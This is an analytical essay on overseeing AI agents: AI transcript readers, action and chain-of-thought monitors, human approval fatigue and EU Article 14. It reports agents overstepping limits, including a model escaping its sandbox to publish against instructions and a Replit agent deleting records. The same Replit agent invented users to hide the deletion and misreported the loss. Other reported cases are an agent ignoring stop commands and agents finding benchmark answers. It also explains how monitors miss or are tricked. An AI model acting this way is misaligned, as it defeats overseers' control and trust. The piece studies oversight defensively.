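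The transcripts revealed behaviour that is not visible in test scores. A benchmark for web research gives zero points both to an agent that gives up and to one that publishes the user's credit card number. In eight runs on that benchmark, agents found the test's answers online. In a simulated airline booking, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000.

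Docent also helped the team find a mistake in the airline test. The agent supplied with the test came with worked examples that included some actual test questions. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the affected runs and had to exclude them from its results. That left 1,634 transcripts for the main analysis. The table shows some of what Docent flagged in them.

| Behaviour flagged | Benchmark | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
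|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | Web research | 67% | 45% |
| Broke an instruction | Reproducing published research | 63% | 28% |
| Met an obstacle such as a browser crash | Web research | 56% | 2% |
| Made an error with a tool | Scientific programming | 98% | 100% |

The last row shows why it helps to search the successful runs too. Someone who read only the failed runs in scientific programming might have blamed tool errors, but every successful run contained them too. Even when an error is much more common in failed runs, that doesn't prove it caused the failures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that they would have to correct an error and rerun the agent from that point to find out whether it would have succeeded.

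To check Docent's labels, the team read 116 flagged runs for one question on each of three benchmarks. Docent's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 87 percent, 94 percent and 100 percent. The 100 percent figure came from only 31 runs, so the true error rate for that question could be as high as 9 percent. For one question, the team also compared Docent's labels with a second model's. The agreement between the two was 0.82 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). If each model had flagged half of the runs, they would have agreed on about 91 percent of them.

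Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure recall, because confirming that a long transcript contains nothing relevant takes much more work than confirming a flag. Precision doesn't measure how many relevant runs Docent missed. If Docent flags ten runs and nine are correct, its precision is 90 percent whether it missed one such run or a thousand. So the team can show that agents found the answers online in eight runs, but not that there were no others.

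The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a collection of tests for AI models, includes a viewer that displays an agent's run step by step. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues rated Inspect's support for analysing logs as limited. The viewer makes a transcript easier to read, but a person still has to choose which transcripts to read.

### Monitors that judge a sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking each action separately isn't enough for long runs. An internal model working on a public programming contest had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's rules asked participants to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model found a way out of its sandbox and published its results on GitHub. Coding agents routinely upload work there, so the upload was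 wrong only because of an instruction the model had received much earlier.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. The monitor checks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session until the user reviews it and decides whether to let the agent continue. The monitor can shorten both the detection delay and the response delay, whereas a summary written after the run can only help people understand what happened.

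OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and some of the misses sound more serious than others. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Because the test used failures that OpenAI already knew about, it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new ones. The recreated runs also didn't always go the same way as the originals, so the model may not have attempted the same misbehaviour each time.

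### Monitors that read the chain of thought

An action often looks the same whatever its purpose. An agent that opens a file of passwords may need one for its task, or may be about to use them somewhere it shouldn't. Its chain of thought may show which. In one of the incidents before the pause, OpenAI's model got past a security check through steps that each looked acceptable, but it wrote openly in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

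Using AI to read the records works only as long as models write out reasoning that others can follow. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, and that messages between agents could gradually become unreadable to people. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

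If a company switches to a model whose reasoning reveals less, the monitor that reads this reasoning will raise fewer alerts, which could easily be mistaken for better behavior. A second monitor that reads only actions would help distinguish the two. Suppose reviewers confirm 50 problems a month that the action monitor found, and the reasoning monitor used to flag 40 of them. If it flags only 20 of 50 after the switch, the new model's reasoning is probably less informative. However, this comparison can't include problems that only the reasoning would have revealed, which are the main reason for reading it.

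### Accuracy on long records

Models also miss more dangerous actions as transcripts get longer. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts in which a coding agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The three models missed it 2 to 30 times as often when it followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when it appeared on its own.

Real transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. Published accuracy figures may therefore be too high for the longest runs, which people are least able to read themselves. Models released since then may do better. Martin and Roger recovered part of the lost accuracy by repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals throughout the transcript. Checking the run repeatedly as it grew also helped, because a dangerous action was still recent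 when the monitor checked.

Session length affects some AI monitors much more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. An average across the seven would be misleading, because if five monitors score 95 percent and two score 55, the average is 84 percent, though none of them performs at that level. A company therefore has to test the model it uses on transcripts as long as its own.

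In *The Oversight Gap*, some transcripts contained nothing that could distinguish right from wrong behaviour. On these, the monitors scored about 50 percent at every length, the same as guessing, and a better model wouldn't have helped.

Length can also cause false alarms. In one test in *Paranoid Monitors*, an agent read a user's emails to find out what she owed her friends, then transferred the money. When transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than harmful ones. Changing the alert threshold would help little, because the harmless runs would still tend to score higher.

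Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder than noticing that it did. To find the first error, a model also has to judge every earlier step correctly. If it is right about each step 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will judge ten steps in a row correctly 60 percent of the time, but 50 steps only 8 percent of the time. The measurements in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) fit this pattern. On the longest quarter of transcripts, models' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points in judging single steps and by 11 to 22 points in finding the first error.

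*DeFA* (2026) presents a method that uses the dependencies between steps to locate the faulty step in a run. It picked the exact step in 46 percent of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17 percent of runs with 33 to 130. Guessing would do much worse in the longer runs, succeeding at most 3 percent of the time, but a reviewer who went straight to the suggested step would still open the wrong one about five times out of six.

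### What summaries leave out

Models do worse on long texts, so it seems sensible to shorten the text first, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes condensing a run into a ledger and then judging the ledger. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, this widened the average difference in score between harmful and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

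*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar benefit when models had to track a changing situation over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when they were given the full history, but a verified summary of the current state preserved it. The decline was hard to detect from the text because the models' answers remained coherent and even became more stable as they became less accurate. A consistent transcript is therefore not good evidence that an agent is tracking the situation correctly.

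In these tests, however, the researchers knew what the summary had to contain, such as the payments in a bank-transfer task. A summary meant to reveal unexpected problems has to include details whose importance nobody knows yet, and there is little room for them. In the example with 20 pieces, each piece has 50,000 tokens, or 50 steps if the agent produces 1,000 tokens per step. A 300-token summary then has room for about four or five words per step. A model would probably summarise most of these steps as "the agent fixed several bugs", which would be accurate even if the agent had turned off a security check during one of them.

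Each further level of summary loses more detail. If an unusual detail has a 90 percent chance of being kept at each level, it has an 81 percent chance of surviving two levels and a 73 percent chance of surviving three. In practice, some details are probably lost much more often, because an odd event that appears in one summary out of hundreds doesn't look like part of a pattern.

Rare events also tend to disappear when software groups records. To protect privacy, Clio normally removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). If 40 people in a million asked for help with the same unusual crime, analysts might never see the group. Anthropic turns this limit off for safety investigations, but Clio still looks for patterns shared by many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse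 and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Summaries are therefore more useful for deciding what to read next than for ruling something out. An operator can reduce the loss by also running a monitor on the full text of each piece to flag single dangerous actions before the summaries omit them.

### Errors that the reader and the agent share

An AI reader may misjudge an agent because the two are alike. METR's AI analysts shared a model with some of the agents they studied. In the leaderboard study, GPT-5 produced the Docent labels and was also one of the nine models tested. If GPT-5 treats a certain shortcut as acceptable, it may take the shortcut as an agent and fail to flag it as a reader. Kapoor and colleagues' check of flagged runs couldn't have revealed this, because the affected runs would not have been flagged.

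Links to the source text are the simplest safeguard. If a summary includes a claim that an agent bought something without permission, with a link to the step, a reviewer can check it in a minute or two. Sumers and colleagues used citations this way. But links protect only against false claims, because an event missing from the summary has no link.

Using several different models to read the records can catch some of the events that a single model would miss. Suppose each of two models misses 10 percent of harmful acts, and a flag from either triggers a human review. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 percent, but if they miss the same acts, they still miss 10 percent and the second model adds only false alarms.

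Comparing what two readers find also gives an estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 40 real problems, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same. The second reader found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 percent, so its own 30 are probably about 60 percent of the total, which would be 50. The two readers found 46 different problems, so about four remain. This also assumes that the readers make mistakes independently. Readers with similar blind spots find more of the same problems, which makes the estimate too low.

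Some evidence suggests that different models can do this kind of reading. In *AutoRAS* (2026), people labelled 100 short transcripts for nine types of failure, and four models from three companies matched between 94.9 and 96.6 percent of the labels. The cheapest model cost 17 cents for the whole set and did almost as well as the best, which cost $3.62. But these scores may be less impressive than they look, because if only one label in 20 marked a failure, a model that never flagged anything would be right 95 percent of the time. The value of combining the four models also depends on whether they made the same mistakes, which the result doesn't show.

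Planted test cases, such as the synthetic attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI use, measure recall more directly. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio describes common uses correctly, but it doesn't show how well Clio finds rare ones. To test that, an operator would have to hide a few unusual cases among a very large number of ordinary records.

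A modest number of planted cases is enough for a useful estimate of the AI reader's recall. If an operator plants 100 and the reader finds 85, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between 77 and 91 percent. The planted cases should be in transcripts as long as the operator's real ones, since Martin and Roger's results show how much performance can drop with length. The operator should also repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model or the reader's, because a new agent may reveal less in its reasoning and a new reader may miss different things.

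## What human overseers can still do

An AI reader can pick out a suspicious act, but a person may still have to decide whether to allow it, stop it or undo it. People can approve each act beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

| Role | What the person sees | Time to judge | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each act | One proposed act, often a bare command | As long as needed, since the agent waits | So many requests arrive that people stop reading them |
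| Watching and interrupting | A moving stream of messages and actions | Until the act takes effect, sometimes under a second | The person is looking elsewhere, or the stop comes too late |
| Reviewing afterwards | The finished work or the full transcript | Hours or days | The harm may be permanent, or the record too long to read |

### Approving each act

Requiring approval seems the safest arrangement because nothing happens until a person agrees, but it depends on that person reading the request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of requests, and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve an even higher share. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human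 oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that an AI reviewer at OpenAI approves around 99 percent of the requests it judges.

Planting a dangerous request is a better test of human reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

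The true rate for ordinary users may well be higher, because the testers weren't working on their own code and so had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The decline looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, since people who approve without reading get through more requests.

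If fatigue is the cause, asking for approval more often can make the process less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing a system that asks its reviewer to approve five actions a day with one that asks for five hundred approvals. Its results come from modelling, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. If a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, the average over 500 requests is about 6 percent. The reviewer would then catch more dangerous commands in a list of 500 than in a list of 50 only if the longer list contained nearly three times as many.

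Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents use file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information (some reports fit both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

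Users often respond to permission requests by turning them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

Even a person who reads every request may miss their combined effect. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him the data was lost for good. Huang argues that people authorise a task, while the software checks single operations, each of which can look plausible. A log could list 47 approvals without showing what the approved operations did together.

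Asking people to approve a plan brings the decision closer to the outcome. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of single requests. They probably read plans more carefully, though they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

### Watching and interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve less and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Meanwhile, interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

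Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who approve everything automatically have no requests to reject, so some of their interruptions may replace rejections. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many problems people overlooked.

Most interruptions also seem to be about getting the work done. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 percent of cases). In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Although these figures strongly suggest that people steer their agents, they are weak evidence that people would catch a harmful act.

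The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, long enough to read some 180 words at an average pace. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand took more than 45 minutes. Few people would watch closely for that long, because attention fades quickly.

Agents can help by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and that on hard tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. This works only if the agent notices that something is unclear, so an agent that confidently misreads an instruction will continue without asking.

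A stop command also has to work. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it started deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she shut down the program by hand. A reliable stop button therefore has to cut off the program itself, because an agent that has stopped following instructions can't be relied on to obey a message telling it to stop.

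### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing actions later gives people more time, and most mistakes can still be fixed then. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 steps would need prior approval for about eight of them, and people could check the rest later. But software has to identify those eight, and a deleted file can be recovered only while a copy exists.

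People usually review proposed changes to shared code, called pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers tend to approve more of AI agents' pull requests over time, and with less scrutiny. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 percent became more lenient and 35 percent became stricter. The study's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests that habituation is the cause, though better code also needs fewer comments. Other possible explanations are that the agents improved or that reviewers learned when to trust them.

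Some code changes by AI agents are accepted without review by a second person. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, 44.3 percent of a sample of 230 agent pull requests accepted in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and the person who ran the agent may have read the code.

Careful code review can also miss what the agent did along the way. An agent might read a secret key while fixing a bug, and the finished code would look the same as if it hadn't. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample wasn't intended to be representative. The answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate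 their own carelessness.

### Overload and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents overload the people who oversee them and erode the skills those people need.

Users are overloaded partly because they are trying to finish a piece of work while also judging each of the agent's steps, tracking its plan and anticipating side effects. Under this load, people take shortcuts. They accept wrong suggestions (automation bias) and agree more readily with an answer if they see it before forming their own (anchoring).

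The argument about skills goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. Automation does the routine work, so operators get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing. But they still have to take over when it fails, which tends to happen in unusual and difficult situations. Operators become less prepared for this as the automation improves. Someone who has let an agent update a database for two years may have to repair it by hand if the agent breaks it.

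Mitchell and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- People who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions than people who wrote without one.
- People preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them more, and mistook a fluent style or the presence of citations for accuracy.

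The first finding is about agents and supports the claim about shortcuts. The essay experiment is much weaker support for a loss of skill, because the brain may just be less active while a tool does the writing. The evidence for overload is therefore stronger than the evidence for lost skills. To show a lasting loss, researchers could test overseers on unaided work, test them again six months later, and compare them with colleagues who hadn't used agents. Overload and skill loss also need different remedies, since rest can cure fatigue but won't restore a skill.

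Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the models learn to sound confident. The researchers present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

They ask developers and employers for changes such as these:

- Have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, to prevent anchoring.
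- Let the agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all of its changes together.
- Plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.
- Rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.
- Choose reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval, and drop targets that reward volume.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures have drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think harder, and tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A metric can also lose its meaning once it becomes a target. If managers track how long each review takes, a reviewer can leave the window open while doing something else.

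Planted errors are harder to game, and they make problems more common, which may help people notice them. But judging an individual reviewer takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent. A company would do better to use the results to compare working conditions, such as the first and fourth hours of a shift.

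One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents act, rather than returning pages for people to judge as search engines do. The data on agents so far are mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which could be a sign of adaptation, but code reviewers seem to become less careful with practice.

### Displays for reviewers

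Better displays could help people understand what an agent did without reading everything. A timeline shows several agents' actions on the same clock, so a reviewer can quickly see that two of them changed the same file within a minute. Replay takes the reviewer through a run step by step, which helps when the order of events matters but is slow. A diff compares the files before and after, so forty small edits appear as one set of added and removed lines.

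A diff can also miss some of what an agent did. If an agent copies customer data into a new file, uploads it and deletes the file, the diff is empty because the folder is the same before and after. So a reviewer also needs a list of the outside systems the agent contacted. Approval requests could show a command's effects, such as "deletes 1,206 records", alongside the command itself, though software can't always predict what a script will do.

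There is little direct evidence that such displays help reviewers catch more problems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouped changes but don't test them, and list evaluating new designs as future work. In the Microsoft experiment with a dashboard for parallel coding agents, developers completed more tasks but didn't feel significantly more in control.

A proper test could build on Anthropic's study with planted commands. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same agent runs with the same hidden faults, showing one group a list of commands and the other a timeline with grouped changes. They would then compare how many faults each group caught, how many harmless acts it flagged, and how long it took.

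### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
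- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed this article, among other duties.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every act, which would be impossible at 100 acts a second. Huang criticises it for never specifying whether oversight must apply to single operations, whole tasks or outcomes. A company could therefore argue that it complies by having people set limits, watch a summary and press a stop button when necessary. People can do this even when the system runs at machine speed, as long as the button works and the system can stop safely. Some acts can't be reversed, so a fast agent that makes payments may need a delay before the money leaves the account.

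The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is easy to meet formally but may achieve little. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more, but knowing about the danger didn't make them careful. If "effectively" means that overseers catch problems in practice, regulators would need evidence such as the share of planted errors they catch.

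### Can people stay in charge?

Srikumar and Nguyen believe that people can keep control if companies build better monitoring tools and concentrate on the agents that could do the most harm. Their case is strongest where a decision requires expertise. For example, when a monitor flags an agent that is taking on a new client for a bank, someone has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. If software handles the routine cases, an expert has time to think about the few that remain.

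Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are needed but doubt that they are enough. A good display still relies on the reader's attention and judgement, and it can't fix an excessive workload or give reviewers knowledge they lack. This argument is convincing if a company buys a dashboard and changes nothing else. It is weaker if the company also limits how many cases each reviewer gets, but then the company has to hire more reviewers as its number of agents grows, or let its monitors dismiss more cases.

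Kolt doubts that monitoring will be enough, because agents act quickly and at large scale, and they make decisions that people can't interpret. He compares the problem to hiring a person who knows more about the job than the employer does. If a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping platform, it may be unclear how often the agent should ask for consent, whether it may hand work to other agents, and who pays if it harms someone. Monitoring won't settle these questions, so Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability. If companies have to pay for harm, they have a reason to prevent even the kinds they would be unlikely to detect as they happen.

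Liability takes effect slowly, and only if someone can trace the harm to a responsible person or company. Blycha and colleagues expect such tracing to be difficult under existing legal processes. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, a case in which investigators already knew whose agents were responsible. The law can't replace a check that works within seconds, though Kolt is probably right that oversight needs legal support.

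Others conclude that AI systems must do the monitoring. In an illustrative example from OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 actions by coding agents. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. An AI reviewer judged the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the AI reviewer, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

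If each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform acted every ten seconds and a person took one minute to answer each request, the requests would occupy about 13,000 people at any moment without the AI reviewer and 54 with it.

The AI reviewer may also be more accurate than a tired person. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have blocked just under 90 percent.

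A monitor may share the faults of the agent it watches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test in which a model-based check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The agent, which runs on a similar model, had presumably misread the user in the same way.

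Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent can't use them to win approval. This removes one source of shared error, but the agent and the check may still interpret the user's words the same way. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have tricked OpenAI's reviewer into approving harmful commands, and that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The reviewer also has no view of what happens inside the sandbox.

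A fourth group would limit what agents can do before trying to watch them. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, starts from Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, which implies that no general method can determine for every program whether its behaviour will follow a given rule. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, therefore proposes that agents should only be able to *request* outside effects, such as sending an email or changing a database. A single gate checks every request as it arrives and carries it out only if the agent has permission, which doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

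If a company checks an agent's outgoing emails for private data but also lets the agent open websites, the agent could leak the data by putting it in a web address, which the email filter doesn't check. McCann's gate would require permission for the web request too. The theorem rules out only a perfect check for all programs, so it is a weaker argument than it seems. A monitor that is right 99 percent of the time is still possible, and McCann accepts that several imperfect checks together can be safe enough for many uses.

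Srikumar and Nguyen's objection to limits is that somebody has to predict the failures. This applies only partly to McCann's design, because the gate covers every route to the outside, including routes nobody thought of. But somebody still has to decide what the gate permits. OpenAI's agents had permission to use the software store that they turned into a message board and a way onto the internet. A gate that allowed ordinary use of the store might have let the first messages through.

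There is a good case for setting limits first, because they leave overseers much less to watch. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox handled 93 percent of actions before any reviewer was involved. How safe that is depends on where people draw the boundary, and McCann concedes that a system will faithfully enforce a bad policy. But people can work out the policy before the agent starts, when they have time to think.
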